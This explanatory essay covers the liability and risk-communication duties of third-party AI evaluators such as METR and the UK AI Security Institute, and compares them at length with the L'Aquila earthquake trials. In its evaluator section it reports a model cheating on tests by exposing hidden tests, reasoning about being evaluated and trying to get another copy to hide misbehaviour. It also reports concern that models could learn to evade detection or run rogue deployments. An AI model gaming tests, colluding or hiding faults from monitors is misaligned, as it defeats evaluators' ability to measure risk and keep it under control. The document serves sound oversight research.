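# Liability and communication duties of AI evaluators who give probabilistic risk advice

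## Who evaluates AI models and what their risk advice says

An AI evaluator is a person or body, other than the team that built an AI model, that tests the model or reviews its developer's safety claims. Governments, nonprofits and companies all run evaluators. Evaluators work mostly on frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, and look for large harms, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) acting outside their developer's control. They can rarely say for certain whether such a harm will happen, so they give a risk judgement, a statement in numbers or words of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A decision-maker, usually the developer and sometimes a minister or regulator, then chooses whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

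Scientists who monitor volcanoes and earthquakes have given advice about uncertain risks for decades, and some have ended up in court. In 2012 an Italian court convicted seven people of manslaughter over their part in the advice that preceded the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though six later won their appeals. AI evaluators now face the same problems of what to tell people when the evidence is weak and who is responsible if the advice turns out badly.

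### The evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is state-funded, and the UK government presents it as the leading body of its kind in the world. According to the government, its staff test models before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute says it also aims to help governments understand the risks. It cannot compel developers to hand anything over, because testing in Britain is voluntary. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

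Access therefore depends on goodwill, and developers have shown a fair amount of it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

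The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to give both institutes their models before release. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft said the purpose was to evaluate the models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how the two institutes found weaknesses in their systems and helped to fix them, so some of what outsiders know about CAISI comes from the companies it tests.

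METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the British institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts nothing from AI companies except a large allowance of free model use. Its evaluation reports are public. Of the fifteen in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

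Developers that partner with evaluators have usually had some control over what is published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions. It also warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In September, METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

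METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto the public report, but each could redact its own information. Each could also leave the pilot at any point before approving disclosures, and its departure would not be announced. METR disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls.

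In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. The assessors could share their highest-level conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

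Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users, instead asks whoever commissions the work to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it takes staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Every new project starts at the strictest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to publish must make the case for relaxing it.

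Large commercial firms are newer to the field. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work inside Anthropic, attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing how models behave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

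The developer controls access to the model, whoever pays for the evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators get access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of these writers work at METR or Apollo, so they know such contracts first-hand. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, gives a broadly similar picture of the field's maturity. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) found few organisations able to do rigorous work and no technical standards that would make different assessors' results comparable.

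### What the advice looks like

Some advice takes the form of a test score. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting flaws in the test environment to expose hidden tests. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

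Other statements express only a possibility. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them highly robust. As with the familiar statement that an evaluator "cannot rule out" a harm, a reader could in good faith take this to mean a probability of 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

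A verbal risk level has the same defect. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models "were low", but added that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A busy official may remember only the word "low". If people take a message to mean that no protective action is needed, it reassures them, whatever its author intended. The UK government ran a similar risk when it announced that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests, since readers can easily forget that the claim covers only those tests.

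None of these statements gives a probability for the harm itself. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show why that is difficult. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. They examined a small fragment of one, about misuse for cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole fragment, one would have to be 99.3 per cent sure of each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence on questions about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. They note that an argument with several independent lines of support might support higher confidence.

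### Why the judgement is hard

Barrett and colleagues compare the evaluator with a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If the forecaster has been wrong one time in twenty, listeners can be 95 per cent confident in the next forecast. AI evaluators have no such record for catastrophes, because these are rare or have never happened. Harmless trials provide only limited evidence. By a standard statistical rule, if a run of trials has no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about three divided by the number of trials. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, all of which must resemble real use.

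A test also doesn't show the most a model can do, because the same model may do more with more money, better tools or cleverer instructions. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget evaluations can lead policymakers to underestimate a model's cyber abilities. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities have also become harder to measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead.

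### Two errors, and what an outcome proves

Anyone who issues warnings can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when no harm follows the warning, and a missed event, when harm comes without one. An evaluator needs better evidence to reduce both, because with the same evidence she can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If she warns at a 1 per cent chance of disaster, for example, she will miss fewer disasters than if she waits for 50 per cent, but she will raise many more false alarms.

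An evaluator's low risk estimate can be correct even if a model later causes serious harm, though people may cite the estimate against her. Suppose she correctly puts the chance of serious harm at 2 per cent for each of fifty unrelated models. The chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent.

The disaster is still some evidence against her estimate. If a rival had said 20 per cent for the same model, the harm was ten times likelier on that figure than on her 2 per cent, so an observer who had trusted both equally should favour the rival's by ten to one. But an observer who had good grounds to trust her figure over the rival's by twenty to one should still favour hers, by two to one. Those grounds have to come from how she reached the figure: what she tested, what she left out and whether she admitted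 leaving it out. A harmless outcome is weaker evidence than a disaster, because its probability was 98 per cent on her figure and 80 per cent on the rival's.

### Criminal and civil liability

An adviser may face a criminal or a civil case. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction brings punishment. In a civil case the person who suffered the harm sues, usually for compensation. Criminal guilt normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in English and American civil courts the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. One event can lead to both kinds of case. For example, carelessness that causes a death can be both a crime and a civil wrong, although English law requires gross negligence for manslaughter and Italian law does not.

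The usual civil claim over careless advice is negligence, which in English and American law has four elements, and the claimant must prove them all:

- Duty: the adviser had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm this claimant. For an AI evaluator this is an awkward point, because the evaluator's agreement is with the developer and the victim may be a stranger to both.
- Breach: the adviser took less care than a competent person would have taken in the same position, with what was knowable at the time. A 2 per cent forecast that ends in disaster is no breach in itself. Hiding that the tests ran for only ten days might be.
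- Causation: the carelessness made a difference. If the developer would have released the model whatever the evaluator had told it, the claim fails.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. A sloppy evaluation of a model that harms nobody gives no one a case.

The last element makes evaluators more likely to be held liable for missed events than for false alarms. A missed event gives injured people an obvious grievance, while a false alarm mostly delays a developer and reduces its sales, and courts are much slower to compensate purely financial loss. An evaluator who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore warn too often.

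### The comparison with volcanoes

Volcanologists and seismologists are probably the long-established professionals most similar to AI evaluators. They too advise officials on rare disasters from incomplete evidence, and precautions such as evacuating a town are costly. The public has seen their forecasts succeed and fail, and judges have ruled on some of the failures.

The comparison has two important limits. The owner of the land a volcano stands on does not commission the eruption forecast or edit the draft, but an AI developer often does something close to both when its model is evaluated. The developer can also alter the hazard itself by adding safeguards or withholding the model, whereas a civil protection chief cannot alter a volcano.

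Unlike a volcano, an AI model can react to being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to escape detection. Ordinary testing before release cannot show whether such a model behaves better or only hides its faults better, according to METR.

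## The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 and the trials of its advisers

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a senior official with manslaughter over reassurances the public had received six days before the earthquake. The criminal case ended in 2015, and civil courts were still ruling on related claims in 2024.

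### The swarm and the meeting

Tremors around L'Aquila became more frequent in January 2009, and some schools evacuated. From February the media reported a series of predictions by Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the nearby Gran Sasso physics laboratory. Giuliani used detectors of his own design to measure radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and claimed he could predict earthquakes from the readings. Seismologists do not regard radon as a reliable sign of a coming earthquake. Giuliani had no official standing, but some people left their towns because of his predictions.

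At least two of Giuliani's predictions were false alarms, according to *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013). Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist, chaired the international commission that reviewed earthquake forecasting after the disaster. He knew of no hard evidence that Giuliani had given anyone a valid prediction of the 6 April earthquake.

Government scientists replied to Giuliani publicly that nobody had a validated method of predicting earthquakes, that swarms of tremors were common in this part of Italy, and that the probability of a larger earthquake remained small. Jordan considered all of this technically correct, but people stayed anxious. On 30 March the strongest tremor so far, about magnitude 4, shook the city. The next day the Civil Protection Department, the national agency that manages disasters, took the unusual step of convening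 its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, in L'Aquila.

Before the meeting, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official in a phone call that investigators had tapped that the experts were coming "because we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting was to be "more of a media operation". He said the experts would explain that a hundred magnitude-4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and the damaging earthquake would then never come. The recording became public only after the trial of the seven defendants had begun.

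Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, went to L'Aquila in his place. A few hours before the experts met, he recorded a television interview in which he said the scientific community had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". The interview aired after the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, so viewers could easily mistake his words for the experts' conclusion. Some press accounts still say he gave the interview after the meeting.

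The meeting was short. According to minutes quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Enzo Boschi, president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), said that many small earthquakes were not in themselves a precursor. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who was the commission's acting president, said there was no reason to treat a run of low-magnitude tremors as the precursor of a strong one. According to *about the L'Aquila trial*, by the seismologist Warner Marzocchi, the commission's brief report made three points: nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake in the short term was unlikely.

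Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April a magnitude-3.9 tremor shook the city, and another followed after midnight. Vincenzo Vittorini, a resident, discussed with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside. He remembered the official statements that each shock made a big one less likely, and persuaded them to stay in their flat. At 3.32 a.m. the main earthquake, of magnitude 6.3, brought the building down, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

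### How the reassurance worked

The discharge theory is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly 2,800 times as much as a tremor of magnitude 4. Bertolaso's hundred tremors would have released less than 4 per cent of the energy of the earthquake that came. Small earthquakes also change the stresses in the surrounding rock and can set off others, so seismologists expect more earthquakes after an earthquake, not fewer. But the theory sounds like physics, and it could comfort a worried person by making each new tremor seem like a good sign.

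Jordan quotes the commission's conclusion at the meeting that a sequence of small tremors cannot be considered "a sure predictor of a strong event". Most seismologists would accept this but consider it incomplete, because small tremors can be a poor predictor of a strong earthquake and still raise its probability a great deal. Similarly, most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack but should still see a doctor.

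Jordan thinks that Giuliani's predictions "snookered" the authorities into answering yes or no to whether a larger earthquake would hit. No expert could honestly give a conclusive answer. The nearest honest answer was "almost certainly not, though the chance is much higher than usual", which becomes "no" if the only choices are yes and no. The scientists were refuting a man who claimed to know that an earthquake was coming, while residents wanted to know whether it was sensible to sleep indoors that night.

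By local custom, people in that part of Italy left the house after a strong shock and spent the night outdoors, which required no forecast and meant one bad night's sleep. Jordan calls the authorities' reassurance an "anti-alarm", a message that people understood as a categorical statement that no large earthquake would occur. If the authorities had said nothing, some families would probably have followed the custom, so the reassurance left them worse off.

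### High gain, low probability

Calculations made after the earthquake suggest a forecaster could have told the city that the chance of a large earthquake there within three days had risen from about 1 in 200,000 in ordinary times to about 1 in 1,000 by the last days of the swarm. The ratio of the two probabilities, here about 200, is called the probability gain. Jordan estimated that the swarm had raised the probability "perhaps as much as 100-fold", which is of the same order.

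Seismologists call such a situation "high gain, low probability". The estimated probability had risen greatly, but an official who ordered an evacuation at 1 in 1,000 would have raised a false alarm 999 times out of 1,000. L'Aquila was not unusual in this respect. The international commission found that short-term models can raise the estimated probability of a large earthquake by a factor of 100 to 1,000 under favourable circumstances, but that it usually stays below 1 per cent per day even in areas of high seismicity.

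The two figures are useful for different decisions. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate the city should look at the probability, which made evacuation hard to justify. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the city's roughly 70,000 residents died, so an average resident's chance of being killed over those three days was something like 1 in 200,000. But the danger was far greater in a badly built block than in a sound one. Under the cost-loss rule, acting is justified when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. The rule could therefore justify a night outdoors for a family in a weak building but not an evacuation of everyone.

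Officials could have said that a strong earthquake was still unlikely but much more likely than usual, and advised people to check their buildings, keep shoes and a torch by the bed, and sleep outside after a strong shock if that was their custom. Nobody had worked out such advice beforehand. The international commission looked at China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States and found that none had systematically studied which precautions are suitable when the probability of a strong earthquake is well above normal but still low.

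An AI evaluator may face the same combination of a large relative increase and a low absolute risk. For example, tests might suggest that a new model is fifty times more likely than the last one to help somebody cause a disaster, but that the chance is still only 1 in 1,000. "The risk remains low" would be accurate, but it would omit the fiftyfold increase, which might lead a developer to add safeguards.

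### The convictions of 2012

In the documents they filed, prosecutors accused the seven advisers of a "generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. When news of the planned prosecutions had broken in June 2010, many scientists had assumed that the advisers were being punished for failing to predict an earthquake. In its verdict, the Tribunale di L'Aquila described the charge as a failure in their duties to evaluate the risk and to inform people clearly, correctly and completely.

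Besides De Bernardinis, Boschi and Barberi, the defendants were Giulio Selvaggi, who directed the national earthquake centre; Claudio Eva, an earth physicist; Gian Michele Calvi, an earthquake engineer; and Mauro Dolce, who ran the Civil Protection Department's seismic-risk office. The trial began in September 2011. On 22 October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had asked for.

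Billi also banned them from public office for life. He awarded 7.8 million euros in damages and made the Prime Minister's office jointly liable, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The convictions concerned 29 of the dead. The prosecution argued that these people would have left their homes that night if the authorities had not reassured them.

Billi explained the verdict in a 943-page document. He considered the experts' analysis "superficial, approximate and generic". He held that, as members of the commission, they had legal duties to assess the danger and inform people about it, and had neglected both. He also blamed them for not challenging the discharge theory, which he believed Barberi had raised during the meeting. According to Physics World, he thought their guilt was greater because they had consciously and uncritically taken part in Bertolaso's media operation.

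To convict, Billi also had to connect words spoken on 31 March with deaths on 6 April. Italian lawyers call this psychological causation, in which one person's statement leads another to make a fatal choice. Galluccio (2014), who analysed the verdict for an Italian criminal law journal, treats it as one of the two main questions in the case, alongside fault. It is hard to prove because no scientific law links a television interview to a decision to go to bed. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, writes that the trial court solved this with a model of social representations, a social psychology theory about the beliefs a community shares. On this account, the experts' authority changed the shared beliefs of people in L'Aquila about the tremors, and the 29 acted on the new belief.

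### The appeals of 2014 and 2015

On 10 November 2014 a panel of three appeal judges, headed by Fabrizia Francabandera, acquitted the six scientists. It convicted De Bernardinis over thirteen deaths, acquitted him over the other sixteen, and reduced his sentence to two years. Relatives and residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame", and some said that the Italian state had acquitted itself. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, had expected the court to shorten the sentences but not to put all the blame on De Bernardinis and the Civil Protection Department.

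The judges published 389 pages of reasons the following February. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015, *Science*) reports that they called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious". They agreed with Billi that official reassurances had been decisive in keeping some of the victims indoors, which the defence had strongly disputed, but they rejected his view of who had given the reassurances.

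The judges held that De Bernardinis had spread the discharge theory, which relatives of many of the dead said had persuaded them they were safe. They found him guilty of "negligence and imprudence" in his remarks to the television journalist. They saw no evidence that the commission had discussed the theory, so they held that its members could not be blamed for leaving it unchallenged.

The appeal judges also rejected Billi's way of measuring fault. Italian law recognises specific fault, which means breaking a rule laid down in a law or regulation, and generic fault, which means carelessness, imprudence or lack of skill. The trial prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, had argued that the defendants broke specific duties that the law imposed on members of the commission. The appeal judges found the law, the 1992 act on civil protection, too vague to support this argument. Crispi similarly regards the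 relevant articles as precautionary, setting out the purposes of the system without telling an individual expert what a careful person must do. The judges held that the scientists should be assessed on whether they had followed the science of the time, and that by this test they had done nothing wrong.

On 20 November 2015, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal and civil appeals, rejected every appeal by the L'Aquila prosecutors and the victims' families, which made the six acquittals final, according to INGV. It also rejected the appeals by De Bernardinis and the Prime Minister's office.

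The prosecutor at the Court of Cassation, Maria Giuseppina Fogaroni, had asked for this outcome. According to Blitz Quotidiano, she argued that the commission's message was never reassuring enough to overcome residents' alarm, but that the De Bernardinis interview certainly was. De Bernardinis's two-year sentence was suspended.

Because of the acquittals, the Civil Protection Department demanded in spring 2015, around the sixth anniversary of the earthquake, that some of the families repay their share of the 7.8 million euros, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

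Bertolaso, who had planned the meeting, stood trial separately. A court acquitted him on 30 September 2016, a few days before the charges would have expired, according to the news agency AGI (2016). In the end, only De Bernardinis, who had repeated the theory on television, remained convicted.

### Why blame stopped at one official

The order of events on 31 March explains much of the trials' outcome. De Bernardinis recorded his interview before the scientists met, so nothing they said at the meeting could have caused his statements. Residents heard the interview, not the minutes of the meeting. For thirteen victims, the courts accepted that the interview led them to believe the tremors were harmless and to stay inside, where they died in the collapse. The appeal court based this on generalisations from ordinary life, which Italian lawyers call maxims of experience, rather than on Billi's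 theory of social representations. It convicted him over some deaths and not others, so it must have considered the evidence about each victim and not only the mood of the city.

The strongest complaint against the scientists is that they did not correct De Bernardinis in public, although at least two of them were prominent enough for people to listen. But Italian criminal law punishes a failure to prevent a harm only if the person had a legal duty to prevent it. Billi thought the law gave the commission's members a duty to inform people, whereas the appeal judges found that law too vague to convict anyone of breaking it. After the meeting, Barberi appeared beside De Bernardinis at a press conference that the prosecution considered reassuring, but the appeal judges were not persuaded that this made Barberi or his colleagues responsible for the interview.

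The appeal court's account of the science is much weaker. The judges thought there had been no reason to believe that the swarm increased the risk of a major earthquake, and that scientists had taken seriously the idea that small earthquakes can trigger larger ones only since L'Aquila. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna who was then a member of the Major Risks Commission, told Cartlidge that it was "scientifically false" to say that a cluster of earthquakes does not change the probability of a big one. He said that 99 swarms in 100 lead to nothing, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign.

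Mulargia is right about this. Seismologists had been modelling how earthquakes trigger one another since the 1980s. In October 2009, less than six months after the earthquake, the international commission judged that such models gave the best validated short-term forecasts available. His figure of 1 in 100 is also consistent with the retrospective figure of 1 in 1,000, because his covers a whole swarm and the lower one covers three days.

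His objection undermines the finding that the scientists' analysis was faultless. If the swarm had multiplied the danger and specialists could have known it, then the scientists left out the most useful thing they had to say when they told the authorities only that small tremors are not a precursor. The objection is a weaker argument for restoring the convictions, because a prosecutor would still have to show that a fuller analysis would have reached the public, even though the department had called the meeting to calm people down and its deputy head had already given his interview. So the courts were probably right to acquit the six, but part of their reasoning was bad.

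### The civil rulings

Families also sued for compensation, and the civil courts have not treated them consistently. In 2010, two lawyers decided to sue the Prime Minister's office instead of joining the criminal case, because the Major Risks Commission is an advisory body of that office. After De Bernardinis's conviction became final, the civil court in L'Aquila ordered the office to pay thirty claimants eight million euros, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. The judge held that the office had a duty to supervise De Bernardinis, since it heads his department, and could have checked whether his statements were correct. These claimants had not been parties to the criminal trial, so the judge considered afresh whether De Bernardinis's words had affected their relatives.

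The families of seven students lost a similar claim. The civil court cleared the Prime Minister's office in 2022, and the L'Aquila Court of Appeal upheld that decision in a ruling that became public in July 2024. It also ordered the families to pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs (ANSA, 2024). The judges attributed the deaths to the students' own "incautious" decision to stay inside. According to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, they found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students, and therefore no causal link.

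The judges also accepted that the experts at the meeting, apart from De Bernardinis, had not set out to calm the public, as passages quoted in L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* show. Italian civil courts require only that a causal link be more likely than not, so the families lost under a lower standard of proof than the one used to convict De Bernardinis. Their case seems to differ from that of the thirty successful claimants in the evidence about particular people, such as whether a victim had heard the reassurance and used to go outside after a tremor.

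Press accounts differ on where the students died. L'Unione Sarda says they died in various collapses, while L'Indipendente says all seven died in a block at via Gabriele D'Annunzio 14, which it calls the Casa dello Studente, the student hostel. The hostel was on via XX Settembre, so L'Indipendente has confused two buildings.

Journalists have often confused this case with a judgment of October 2022 about a block of flats in via Campo di Fossa, where 24 people died. Relatives of some of them sued over bad construction and poor official oversight, not over the advice. The court put 40 per cent of the blame on the builder, who had since died and whose heirs were the defendants, and 15 per cent each on the interior and infrastructure ministries, according to ANSA (2022). It put the remaining 30 per cent on the victims and cut the compensation accordingly. VelvetMag reported that the judge, Monica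 Croci, considered it careless to have stayed in bed after two shocks that everyone had noticed, one late on 5 April and one soon after midnight.

The court dismissed the claim against the city council. The council then asked the families to reimburse its legal costs, according to L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023). That article counts 27 victims, while other reports count 24.

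Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose 25-year-old daughter Ilaria Rambaldi died in via Campo di Fossa, found the ruling absurd. She said the young people had gone to bed because they had heard that more small shocks meant more energy discharged. Her objection is serious because the Court of Cassation had upheld a senior official's conviction for persuading people that it was safe to stay indoors, and seven years later the civil court in L'Aquila reduced the compensation for people who had stayed indoors. The rulings are legally compatible, since each judge decided on evidence about different victims and defendants. But people who relied on the official advice had good reason to expect that nobody would call them careless for it.

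### Science on trial, or officials on trial

Many scientists saw the case as a prosecution of science, and journalists compared the defendants with Galileo. The American Geophysical Union, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and other bodies wrote to Italy's president in protest, and more than 5,000 scientists signed a petition. The Seismological Society of America told the president that no one could predict earthquakes and that prosecuting people for failing to do so did not serve science or society.

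The legal scholars Alberto Alemanno and Kristian Cedervall Lauta reject this account in *The L'Aquila Seven* (2014). They write that the seven were accused of professional neglect and failed communication, not of failing to foresee an earthquake they could not have known was coming. According to the accusation, they knew of a small remaining risk and did not tell people about it, and as leading experts they should have known the risk was larger than they thought. Alemanno and Lauta see the case as part of a wider trend towards holding officials responsible after disasters, and note that Chilean prosecutors had charged three officials with manslaughter for not sounding a tsunami alarm in 2010.

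The wording of the charges supports Alemanno and Lauta, but the trial did not keep to communication, and Marzocchi's critique of the 2012 verdict is strongest on this point. He writes that prosecutors insisted the case was not about science, then called scientists to dispute the commission's conclusions. Some of these witnesses attacked the standard method that many countries use to set their building codes, which had identified L'Aquila as a dangerous place. The judge and lawyers argued over the reliability of rival earthquake models, and Marzocchi found their interpretation of the results naive or simply wrong.

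Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues also argue, in *The l'Aquila trial* (2015), that the verdict misused scientific data as though it could have been used to predict the earthquake. They say the reassuring message came neither from the experts' meeting nor from INGV's official reports, and they place much of the blame on the media. Several of them worked at INGV, which Boschi had led, so they were not neutral, but the appeal court reached much the same conclusion about the meeting.

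Marzocchi also argued that the prosecution's claim of "underestimated risk" contained a logical error, because it assumed that scientists who call an event unlikely are wrong if it happens. He quoted the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli's advice not to judge human action by what happens. In 2009 neither Italy nor most other countries had a protocol for advising the public during an earthquake swarm, and he thought it unfair to condemn people by standards learned from the disaster.

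The earthquake did not disprove the commission's statement that a large earthquake was unlikely. That is a good defence of the statement, but not of De Bernardinis's claim that there was no danger because energy was escaping. His claim was false on the day he made it, and it would still have been false if the tremors had died away.

Alemanno and Lauta worried that the convictions, by making experts answer for how people behave in a disaster, might lead people to stop using their own judgement. In L'Aquila, residents' habit of sleeping outdoors was better than the official message. The courts in the later civil cases went to the opposite extreme, expecting residents to use their own judgement after an official had told them there was nothing to worry about.

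### The resignations and the international commission

The physicist Luciano Maiani, by then president of the Major Risks Commission, resigned immediately after the convictions, along with many of its members. Marzocchi wrote that scientists were now afraid and would want legal protection before they said anything in public. Two years later, the Edinburgh seismologist Ian Main welcomed the acquittals and said that fear of prosecution would discourage people from giving an honest opinion.

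A few weeks after the earthquake, long before the trial, the government set up the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection to give an outside opinion on the science. Jordan chaired the commission, which had ten scientists from nine countries. It presented its findings in L'Aquila on 2 October 2009 and published the full report in 2011. The commission was not wholly independent of the affair, since it took its instructions from the Civil Protection Department and Marzocchi was a member.

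Jordan counts the confusion of two roles among the main lessons. Scientific advisers should supply objective information about the hazard, and civil decision-makers should weigh the benefits of protective action against the harm from false alarms and missed events. In L'Aquila the department used the scientists' authority to keep people calm, while the scientists accepted a question that was really about what people should do. The commission concluded that scientists could best keep the roles separate by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no statements. A probability leaves the decision open, whereas a statement of "no danger" makes it for everyone, and nobody can tell afterwards whether a scientist or an official made it.

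The commission also recommended several steps to take before a crisis. Agencies should publish short-term probabilities openly and regularly, even in quiet periods, so that people learn what the numbers normally look like. They should not introduce a new kind of information during an emergency. Experts should review the forecasting models, and agencies should keep testing them against both past and new earthquakes. Governments should set probability thresholds for their alert levels in advance, after weighing costs and benefits.

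Publishing a probability of 1 in 1,000 beside the usual 1 in 200,000 would have made De Bernardinis's interview much harder to give, or at least easier for a journalist to challenge. It is less clear whether it would have saved many lives. The commission said that nobody had yet convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to the long-term hazard maps used for building codes, and it considered those maps the more important protection.

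Separating the roles also does not stop an official from misquoting the scientists or speaking before they do. Advisers therefore need to be free to publish their own assessment and correct false versions of it. The members of the Major Risks Commission did not do this in the six days between the interview and the earthquake. AI evaluators may not have that choice if their contracts require the developer's approval to publish.

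Few countries met the commission's standards when it set them. Jordan, who also sat on the council that evaluates earthquake predictions for California, admitted in 2012 that the council's procedures did not really meet them either.

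## Guadeloupe and Montserrat: from eruption probabilities to evacuation decisions

In contrast to the missed event at L'Aquila, the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe had a long and expensive false alarm in 1976. French officials moved tens of thousands of people away from a volcano, and no major eruption followed. The scientists advising them quarrelled in public throughout. The experience prompted some volcanologists to look for a more orderly way to advise officials, which they used on the nearby island of Montserrat from 1995.

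### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

La Soufrière is a volcano above Basse-Terre, the capital of Guadeloupe. Instruments there normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month, but in March 1976 they recorded 607. On 8 July the volcano exploded, and 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, asked them to return to normal life.

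Officials needed to know whether magma (molten rock) was rising. Steam explosions throw out old rock and are dangerous mainly near the summit, but magma can produce pyroclastic flows, which are avalanches of hot gas, ash and rock that move too fast to outrun. One killed about 28,000 people on Martinique in 1902.

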